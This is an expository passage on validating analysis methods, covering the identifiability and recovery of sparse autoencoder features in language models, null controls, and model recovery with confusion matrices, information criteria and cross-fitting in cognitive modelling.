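Suppose a layer has a feature for animals, f₁, and a perpendicular feature for dogs, f₂, each with strength 1 when present. Of 1,000 activations, 600 contain neither feature, 100 contain only the animal feature and 300 contain both. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyses a case with these proportions. The squared lengths of the activations add up to 700.

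A dictionary could be trained with only one entry, which the autoencoder uses both to detect and to reconstruct. If the entry is exactly f₁, the reconstruction misses the dog feature 300 times, so the squared error is 300 and the dictionary captures 57% of the total. The best entry is a mixture, roughly 0.76f₁ + 0.65f₂, with an error of 46. It captures 93% of the total, although its cosine similarity with the animal feature is only 0.76. When an activation contains only the animal feature, the reconstruction is 0.58f₁ + 0.49f₂, so it wrongly includes the dog feature at about half strength.

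Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this merging **feature hedging**. A second entry removes the need for it, because the dictionary {f₁, f₂} reconstructs everything perfectly. Unfortunately, so does a dictionary that contains f₁ and the combined direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2:

| | Correct dictionary | Alternative dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
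| Sum of all coefficients | 700 | 524 |
| Active entries per activation | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recall of the animal entry | 100% | 25% |

The alternative represents a dog with one active entry instead of two. Its sparsity penalty is lower, so training with a small positive λ favours it over the true representation. The animal entry is then inactive for every dog, and the dog entry includes the animal direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern **feature absorption**.

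If the animal feature never occurred without the dog feature, the data would contain only their sum. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without additional assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. More data of the same kind would not help, as with β and ρ in the learning model.

### Identifiability results for dictionary learning

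Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before anyone applied it to language models. The simplest result assumes a known dictionary and no noise. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than 2k, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer active entries. If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k entries that equals zero, which contradicts the condition.

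Random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a spark of 769, so codes with up to 384 active entries are unique. But uniqueness doesn't help much if the code is impossible to find or if a little noise changes it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore lists stronger conditions. One is low mutual coherence, which means the two most similar directions have a small cosine similarity μ. Another is the restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of directions to be almost perpendicular. A classical bound guarantees that efficient algorithms find the right code if the number of active entries is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. With μ = 0.15, the guarantee covers at most three active entries.

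Learning the dictionary as well is harder, and at best it can be recovered up to the order and scale of its entries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, explains that identifiability then depends on both the dictionary and the process that generates the coefficients. The animal example shows why that process matters, since even perpendicular features can be inseparable if they always occur together.

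Sparse autoencoders have a nearly linear encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such an encoder is probably too simple to learn the usual solutions of the sparse coding problem, which are the ones the practical theory covers. Whether the learned dictionaries meet the conditions above is also poorly understood.

Some theorems apply directly to sparse autoencoders. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), one proves recovery when features are extremely sparse and no two directions have a positive dot product. Another proves that only the true features minimise an approximation of the loss, and this approximation is valid if the features are sparse enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that when features are not sparse enough, they can shrink or vanish from the reconstruction. Nobody knows whether a language model's features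 satisfy any of these assumptions, so the theorems don't guarantee that a dictionary trained on one has recovered its features. Simulations can at least show what happens when specific assumptions fail.

### Tests on synthetic activations

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues started with an easy case, in which an autoencoder with four dictionary entries had to recover four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then let the second feature fire only when the first did, without changing how often it fired. The autoencoder now showed absorption for these two features but still recovered the other two perfectly.

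They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One dictionary entry seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". An entry specific to "short" activated instead and contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this entry to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Once they had removed that direction from the entry, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones.

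Correlation without a hierarchy is less harmful if the dictionary is large enough. In the hedging simulations, a dictionary with one entry per feature recovered merely correlated features correctly. With one entry for two features, the result depended on the type of correlation:

- When the features were independent, the entry matched the more frequent one.
- When they were positively correlated, the entry was a mixture, although a strong sparsity penalty could prevent this.
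- When they were negatively correlated, the entry contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 entries to a trained dictionary, continuing training and checking whether the old entries changed along the new entries' directions. Hedging shrank considerably as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 entries, but never disappeared. But widening the dictionary makes absorption worse, so no width avoids both problems.

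The wrong sparsity can prevent an autoencoder from recovering the true features even when its dictionary is the right size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' firing was correlated, and 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many dictionary entries were still correct but others mixed several features, and with an L0 of 5, every entry was affected.

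They also built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to 5 active entries. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, which had the wrong features. Too few entries are active to represent everything, so the error is lower when each one carries parts of several correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. Goodness of fit was almost unrelated to accuracy in the conflict tasks that Hübner and Pelzer studied, whereas here the autoencoder with the wrong features fits better.

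A possible remedy is to measure the similarity between dictionary entries. Mixing makes entries more alike, and in the simulation their average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with the L0 selected by this measure were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than in the simulation because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model.

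These simulations had few features and no superposition (except in some additional experiments). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on 3,200 random features packed into 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with 20 active on average, and each autoencoder had the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained around 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

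In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a problem for finding rare but dangerous features, because missing them barely changes the reconstruction error. A researcher also could not have used explained variance to identify the best of the four dictionaries.

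*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in a standard benchmark. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of several siblings can be active. The features' firing is also weakly correlated, and some features are much more common than others. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is 0.15, so the classical bound is far below 34 active features.

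The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder at various levels of sparsity, with five random seeds each. The best F1 score was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

Autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which pick one dictionary entry at a time to fit the remaining part of the activation, reconstructed activations best but recovered the known features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A more flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction, much as a model with too many parameters fits noise.

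Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, so a method that fails here is very unlikely to work on a language model. But this argument holds only if the simulation isn't harder than a real model in other ways. A dictionary with a quarter as many entries as features makes some hedging almost inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that real dictionaries are also too small, which is probably true. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, degree of correlation or depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

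Training details also affect recovery. In their tests, the best recovery came from Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first entries have to reconstruct the activation on their own. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own training settings and a different similarity score, Matryoshka came last of four types. Because the settings differed, neither ranking can be attributed to the architecture alone.

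Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they rely on when the true features are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic activations, added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one, and checked whether several popular scores rose with true recovery. Spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with true recovery at some settings. On a real language model, this score and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, could get worse as training progressed. The most reliable score measured how well a few dictionary entries predict labelled concepts across 113 data sets, but even it separated variants of the same architecture poorly.

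### Agreement between training runs

On a real network, researchers can at least retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both autoencoders on the same data in the same order, and each learned a dictionary of about 32,000 entries. They paired the entries one to one across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

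Only 42% of the entries were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Standard autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK.

This is strong evidence that a single run does not find all of a model's features. The unshared entries could still be correct, though. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has entries, two runs could each find a different selection of real ones. Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, although shared entries were easier on average.

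High agreement would not have proved much either, because runs can share a bias. In the example with animals and dogs, every run with a one-entry dictionary should learn the same mixture, because it minimizes the loss, even though that mixture isn't a real feature. Similarly, too low an L0 pushes every run away from the truth and toward mixtures that depend on the same correlations in the data. Comparing runs with each other can only reveal errors that differ between runs, but comparing them with a known truth can also reveal the errors they share.

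Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, provides a practical example of a shared bias. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every autoencoder started from the same random seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on that shared seed.

TopK may even be an example of recovery without stability. It recovered known features best in simulations by Korznikov and colleagues but was less stable than the L1 version in tests by Paulo and Belrose. The data and settings differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a researcher who chose between the two versions by stability alone might pick the one that recovers features less well.

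### Null controls and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested a great many small brain volumes without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% false alarm rate, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 apparent discoveries.

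*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The paper lists examples from most of the field's methods, including sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction. While parameter recovery checks whether a method finds a mechanism that is present, a null control checks for this kind of error.

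The best-known null control for sparse autoencoders is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 entries based on examples of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other text activated the entry.

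In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Reconstruction measures also overlapped. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a high score of this kind is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

The usual defence is that a random network still receives structured input. If the activations going into a layer are x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + ε, multiplying them by a random weight matrix R gives

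Rx = Σᵢ aᵢ(Rfᵢ) + Rε

The strengths aᵢ are as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. The random network does represent these properties of the text, so on this view an autoencoder that finds the directions Rfᵢ has described the network correctly.

Heap and colleagues tested parts of this defence. In one control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores fell to about chance. This supports the defence, because the entries were interpretable only when the input had a stable structure. (Random but fixed vectors for each token were enough to produce high scores.)

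In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one with sparse features and one with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders could represent the sparse-feature data much more sparsely than the noise before the data passed through the network, but the difference was small afterwards. Random networks may therefore also create some apparent sparsity, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main results.

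One measure did separate trained from random networks. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In random models, most entries remained tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. The defence therefore seems largely right about what these autoencoders find, but it doesn't justify relying on the scores, because a method can describe a random network accurately and still provide no evidence about what training has added.

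Méloux and colleagues suggest measuring that addition with a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test was tried on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. With BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomised ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers.

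Another experiment shows that much of the information is already in the input vectors. Probes predicted the geographical coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's input vectors with an R² of about 0.45, and the R² was still 0.38 after the vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training these layers had added something, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest. The null model therefore has to match the claim. To show that later layers compute something new, researchers should randomise those layers and keep the trained input vectors.

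Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the dictionary entries kept their random starting directions throughout training. In the "soft-frozen" version, the entries could move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher. A third version fixed the encoder directions. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single entry detects a labelled concept (0.5 is chance), and causal editing measures whether changing entries alters one fact without affecting others.

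| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This conclusion is a little too strong, because it compares the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline does best on each score. Across all their models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three seeds per condition.

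The soft-frozen version is also a weaker control than it sounds, because its entries can still learn a good deal. An entry with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully frozen dictionary is a better test, and it does clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing. Its probing score is the most worrying result, because random entries detect concepts almost as well as trained ones. With more than 70,000 entries, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is largely why the salmon seemed to respond to photographs too.

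## Model recovery and the confusion matrix

Parameter recovery takes the model for granted. A researcher may recover the learning rate of simulated Rescorla-Wagner learners almost perfectly, but real participants may not learn that way at all. Before concluding that one model describes them better than its rivals, the researcher needs to know how often the comparison picks the right model. Model recovery measures this in four steps:

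1. Take one of the candidate models, draw parameter values for it and simulate the experiment.
2. Fit every candidate to the simulated choices, including the model that generated them.
3. Score the fits, for example with BIC, and note which model wins.
4. Repeat this many times for every candidate.

The results go into a **confusion matrix**, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model the comparison could select. Each cell contains the share of the row's data sets for which the comparison selected the column's model, so every row adds up to 1. A comparison that always selected the generating model would produce ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

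Many modelling studies now include a confusion matrix. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* compared three models using 200 simulated data sets for each, with the same participants, task variables and trials as the real study. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports a 12-by-12 matrix based on simulations that used parameter values estimated from the real participants. Nearly all of its models were recovered well, including the two that had won the model comparison on the real data.

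### Five models of the bandit task

Wilson and Collins simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 trials from each of their five bandit models: random responding with a possible side bias (M1), win-stay-lose-shift (M2), Rescorla-Wagner (M3), the choice kernel (M4) and Rescorla-Wagner combined with the choice kernel (M5). They then used BIC to select the best model for each data set. This method recovered M1 every time but M5 only 30% of the time, and it often confused M3, M4 and M5.

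Much of the confusion came from noise in the simulated choices. Wilson and Collins drew the inverse temperatures from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so half of them were below 0.69. Once the learned values have settled around 0.2 and 0.8, a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a β of 0.69 picks the better machine only 60% of the time. M1 can describe most of this behaviour with a single parameter, as a 60% preference for one side. M5 is also harder to recover because it contains M3 and M4 as special cases, so its four parameters are justified only if reward and habit both have clear effects on the choices.

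Wilson and Collins then added 1 to every inverse temperature and repeated the study. A typical Rescorla-Wagner learner now picked the better machine about 73% of the time, and the matrix became much more diagonal, although the models, task and scoring rule were the same. A researcher who simulates very consistent participants can therefore get a reassuring matrix that doesn't apply to the real participants, who are noisier.

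### From the confusion matrix to the inversion matrix

A confusion matrix gives the probability of each winner when the true model is known. With real data, the researcher knows the winner and wants the probability of each true model. Wilson and Collins call the table of these probabilities the **inversion matrix**. It follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Mᵢ generated the data | Mⱼ won) = P(Mⱼ won | Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ) / Σₖ P(Mⱼ won | Mₖ) · P(Mₖ)

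P(Mᵢ) is the prior probability of model i. If all the priors are equal, they cancel, and each entry is a cell of the confusion matrix divided by the sum of its column. Here are the results for the simplest and the most complex model in the noisier study. The total wins follow from the other two figures.

| | M1 (random responding) | M5 (combination) |
|---|---|---|
| Own data sets won | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
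| Total wins over all 500 data sets | about 185 | about 31 |
| Probability that a win is correct | 54% | 97% |

BIC chose M1 for every data set that M1 generated, but when M1 wins, the probability that it generated the data is only 0.54. M1's own row contributes 1 to the sum of its column, which is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The other four models therefore contribute about 0.85, which means that BIC chose M1 for about 85 of their 400 data sets. BIC chose M5 for only 30% of the data sets that M5 generated, but when M5 wins, the probability that it generated the data is 0.97. Its column sums to 0.30/0.97, or about 0.31, because BIC rarely chose M5 for another model's data.

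A high recovery rate for one model is not enough to trust a win for it. A comparison that selected M1 every time would recover M1 perfectly, but a win for M1 would then be no evidence that M1 generated the data.

Researchers often report how many participants each model fits best, and the same figures show how this count can mislead. If everyone in an experiment used the combined strategy, with parameters like those in the noisier simulation, M5 would fit best for only about 30% of them, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that most people use a simpler strategy.

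Unequal priors can change the answer a lot. Suppose that only 5% of participants press buttons at random and the other four strategies are equally common, at 23.75% each. The probability that a win for M1 is correct is then

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.2375 × 0.85) ≈ 0.20

Selecting M5 is still correct 97% of the time, because M5 was never selected for data generated by M1 and the remaining models have equal priors. But if M5 has a prior of 2% and the other models share the rest equally, selecting M5 is correct only about 71% of the time.

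That last number is fragile because it depends on a single data set, out of the 300 from M2, M3 and M4, that BIC wrongly assigned to M5. With two such errors, the probability would be 55%. A hundred simulations per model are enough to show that M5 recovers badly, but researchers who expect a rare strategy need many more to learn how far to trust a result that favors it.

### Testing the scoring rule

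BIC is partly responsible for the errors in favour of M1. A popular alternative is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = −2·LL + 2k

AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, and BIC's is 6.9 for 1,000 trials. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to add a side-bias parameter to the Rescorla-Wagner model. AIC selects the larger model if its log-likelihood is more than 1 unit higher, while BIC requires about 3.5 units. If the participant has no side bias, standard large-sample theory implies that AIC will still select the larger model about 16% of the time and BIC about 0.9% of the time. If the participant has a small bias, two standard errors from zero, AIC selects the larger model about 72% of the time and BIC only 27%.

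AIC therefore tends to choose models that are too complex, and BIC tends to choose models that are too simple when the data are limited. More trials make BIC's false alarms rarer, but AIC's stay at 16%. Which error matters more depends on the models, the parameter values and the amount of data, so Wilson and Collins suggest trying another criterion if the confusion matrix is far from diagonal. This is good advice as long as researchers choose the criterion using simulated data, because choosing it after seeing the real results would let them pick the one that favours their theory.

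The procedure also includes how researchers combine participants' data. In 2008, Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin used model recovery to compare fitting each person separately with fitting the group's data as a whole. Fitting each person separately identified the right model more often when each person had contributed enough data, and group fits did better otherwise.

Both AIC and BIC count parameters without considering what the parameters do. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, worked with three models of forgetting, each of which gives the probability of remembering something after a time t:

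F1: (1 + t)^−a

F2: (b + t)^−a

F3: (1 + bt)^−a

F2 and F3 have two parameters each, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. But b shifts the time scale in F2 and stretches it in F3, and one of these may let a model mimic competing models more easily than the other, which a parameter count can't show.

### Cross-fitting and landscaping

Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues proposed a way to measure imitation directly in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). Their parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method compares two models, A and B:

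1. Draw observations at random from the real data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Fit both models to this sample.
3. Simulate one data set from A and one from B with the fitted parameter values.
4. Fit both models to both simulated data sets. For each data set, calculate Δ, the fit of A minus the fit of B.
5. Repeat these steps many times. This produces one distribution of Δ for data from A and another for data from B.
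6. Fit both models to the real data and choose the model whose distribution makes the observed Δ more likely.

Suppose A is so flexible that it usually fits B's data slightly better than B does. Δ averages 1 on data from B and 6 on data from A, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Choosing the better-fitting model would wrongly select A for 69% of the data sets that B generated. The two curves cross at 3.5, so the cross-fitting method selects A only if Δ is higher than that, which reduces this error to about 11%. If the real data give a Δ of 2, the method selects B even though A fits better.

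The difference between the crossing point and zero acts as a penalty for flexibility, and simulation determines its size. The more the curves overlap, the more easily the models can be confused in this experiment. In *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Singhaniya point out that the two distributions could share at most one value if the data had no noise and the fits were perfect. Overlap therefore comes from noisy data and imperfect fits, which every real study has. Sometimes one distribution lies inside the other, and the method then needs two boundaries instead of one.

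Wagenmakers and colleagues also described a "data-uninformed" version, which skips the first two steps and draws the parameter values from a range fixed in advance. Schultheis and Naidu compared the two versions and extended the method to more than two models. A single difference cannot summarise three fits, so they represented each simulated data set as a point, with each model's fit as one coordinate, and labelled the point with the model that generated the data. To classify a real data set, they found its ten nearest neighbours among the simulated points and chose the most common label.

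The test covered the three forgetting models in 54 situations, which differed in the number of data points, the amount of noise, the thoroughness of the search and the number of simulations. The data-uninformed version consistently picked the right model more often than choosing the best fit did. The data-informed version rarely did better than the best fit and frequently did worse, although it takes more computing time. More sophisticated classifiers didn't help either, and a neural network rarely did reliably better than chance.

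The data-uninformed version had an advantage in this comparison, however, because it drew parameter values from the same uniform distribution that had produced the test data. A researcher with real participants could not do this. Schultheis and Naidu mention it as a possible reason for the difference. Their results are good evidence for the extension to several models, but weaker evidence against using the data to choose parameter values.

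**Landscaping**, which Navarro, Pitt and Myung proposed in 2004, uses similar simulations mainly to evaluate an experiment. Researchers generate many data sets from each of two models, fit both models to all of them and plot the fit of one model against the fit of the other. If the clouds of points from the two models overlap heavily, the experiment cannot distinguish the models well, and a different design may separate them. When the real data are added to the plot, they are strong evidence for a model if they fall where only its cloud is dense, but weak evidence if they fall in the overlap, even if one model fits slightly better.

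### A winner that cannot produce the behaviour

All of these methods compare models with each other, so the best of them may still be a bad model. Palminteri and colleagues gave an example in 2017, which Wilson and Collins retell. A simulated reward learner plays a reversal task, in which the better and worse options swap. Two models are then fitted to its choices, win-stay-lose-shift and a simple choice kernel. The choice kernel fits better by any quantitative measure, although it only repeats earlier choices and ignores rewards.

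For example, suppose the learner plays 200 trials, and the machines, which pay out 80% and 20% of the time, swap places four times. After each swap, the learner stays with the wrong machine for five trials and then switches. It switches only four times, so a rule that always predicts a repetition is right about 98% of the time. The learner also goes unrewarded on about 52 trials and stays with the same machine after 48 of them. Win-stay-lose-shift wrongly predicts a switch after each of those 48, so it is right only about 76% of the time.

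The repetition rule benefits because the likelihood calculation gives the model the learner's actual earlier choices on every trial. When the learner switches after a reversal, the model gets one prediction wrong. It then receives the new choice as input, so it predicts the following trials correctly without having to detect the reversal.

When a choice kernel model plays the task on its own, its only input is its own earlier choices. It does not respond to reward, so swapping the machines does not make it switch. Researchers therefore simulate the winning model with its fitted parameters as a separate test. They analyse the simulated choices in the same way as the real ones and check whether the model reproduces the important patterns, such as the switch after a reversal.

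The choice kernel fails this test, so researchers should reject it. But they shouldn't simply accept win-stay-lose-shift, because its worse fit shows that it misses something important about the behaviour. Neither candidate generated the data here, and a model that learns from reward over several trials would do better than both.

A model can also fail by performing too well. Wilson and Collins simulated a task with three pictures and three buttons. One button is correct for two of the pictures, another is correct for the third, and the last button is never correct. A "blind" learner ignores the pictures and can get at most two thirds of the trials right. A second learner uses the pictures but chooses so noisily that it also gets about two thirds right. Wilson and Collins then fitted the picture-using model to the data from both learners.

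The model assigned a higher likelihood to the blind learner's choices than to the choices of the learner that used the pictures, because the blind learner was less noisy and therefore easier to predict. But when Wilson and Collins simulated the model with the parameters fitted to the blind learner, it performed much better than the blind learner had. With the parameters fitted to the learner that used the pictures, the simulated learning curve closely matched the original. A high likelihood can therefore mean only that a participant is predictable.

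### Known networks in place of the brain

Model recovery also works when the candidates are neural networks and the data are activations instead of choices. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks as models of the visual system by how well their activations predict recordings from the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that very different architectures get nearly the same scores. In three of four visual areas of the macaque brain, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was below 0.03. Either the networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores don't distinguish better models from worse ones.

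To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with six image-recognition networks whose architectures they knew: three convolutional networks, which apply the same local filters across the whole image, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "mixer". They used each network in turn as the target and tested how well all six explained its activations. The candidate with the correct architecture had different weights from the target because its training had started from a different random seed, except when the target was the mixer, where the candidate was an identical copy.

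The researchers tested two popular scores. Linear regression predicts each unit in the target from a weighted sum of a candidate layer's activations, and the score is the median correlation between predicted and actual activity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers as a whole:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the centred activations of the two layers, with one row per image, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is close to 1 if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both layers.

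With 3,000 units per target layer and 3,200 images of synthetic objects, regression picked the correct architecture for most layers, but it chose the wrong one for several layers in three of the six targets. For example, it matched some layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area would have concluded that the area had recurrent connections. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, though sometimes narrowly. The margins grew when Han and colleagues included all the units in each target layer.

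The architectures were easier to tell apart with photographs and synthetic objects than with textures and noise, which are part of the standard benchmark for early visual areas. Han and colleagues attribute this to how natural the images are. But the set of textures and noise contained only 135 images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the others, so its size may explain part of the difference.

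Neuroscientists usually care less about the exact network than about a general principle, such as whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention, the central operation in transformers. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers on three targets, excluding the exact target architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially. Across the three targets, the groups' CKA scores did not differ significantly at 15 layers, and their regression scores did not differ significantly at 10.

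These results are discouraging because the conditions were much better than in a real experiment. The activations contained no noise, and in the main test the correct architecture was always among the candidates. The regression scores may also be close to their ceiling, since AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A network that ranks first in such a comparison may still compute its answers differently from the brain.

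### Recurrent networks as fitted cognitive models

Psychologists also fit neural networks directly to behaviour. A recurrent network updates a set of hidden numbers after every trial, using the latest choice and reward, and uses them to predict the next choice. Psychologists don't have to specify a learning rule in advance, so the network can learn one that none of them has thought of. This flexibility makes recovery tests especially important.

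Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks with as few as one to four hidden units. A network with one or two units has 40–80 parameters, compared with 2–10 for a typical cognitive model. Under BIC, with 1,000 trials, a 60-parameter network would have to beat Rescorla-Wagner by about 200 log-likelihood units to be preferred. Instead of penalizing parameters, Ji-An and colleagues used cross-validation, scoring every model on trials not used to fit it.

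The simulations included two kinds of agents, reward learners and Bayesian agents, which infer from the outcomes which option is currently better. The tiny networks predicted the agents' choices as well as the models that had generated them. The best network had as many hidden units as the true model had changing internal variables. The method therefore recovered how many variables an agent tracks, which is useful to know about a real animal.

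Equal accuracy does not reveal which strategy an agent uses, because the networks can imitate both. To find this out, Ji-An and colleagues plotted how the network's preference changes after each kind of trial. They measured preference as

L = log(P(option 1) / P(option 2))

which is zero when the network is indifferent. In a simple reward learner, repeated failures move L toward zero. A Bayesian agent treats a failure with one option like a success with the other, so L moves past zero to a preference for the other option. A one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices behaved more like the reward learner, with some additional quirks that none of the standard models included.

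The networks outperformed the cognitive models only when trained on at least 500 to 3,000 trials per animal, although first training a large network on many animals reduced this to 350 in one task. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues used even more data for their recovery test. They trained a network on 500,000 simulated choices by an agent that learned one value for each of two options, and penalized it for every piece of information it carried from one trial to the next.

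The network had five internal variables and used only two. These closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only after the agent had chosen the corresponding option. The method also worked well on a different agent, which tracked its overall reward rate and a preference between the options. The method can therefore find the right structure in principle, but a typical participant completes only a few hundred trials, so researchers would have to repeat the test with realistic amounts of data.

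In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) ran a recovery test before comparing models on data from 862 people. They simulated behaviour from each model and could generally identify which model had generated it, because the less flexible models could not imitate the more flexible ones. On the real data, the best handwritten model predicted 60.6% of choices among four options, and a recurrent network predicted 68.3%. A hybrid that kept the handwritten model's structure but learned its update rules predicted only 60.8%.

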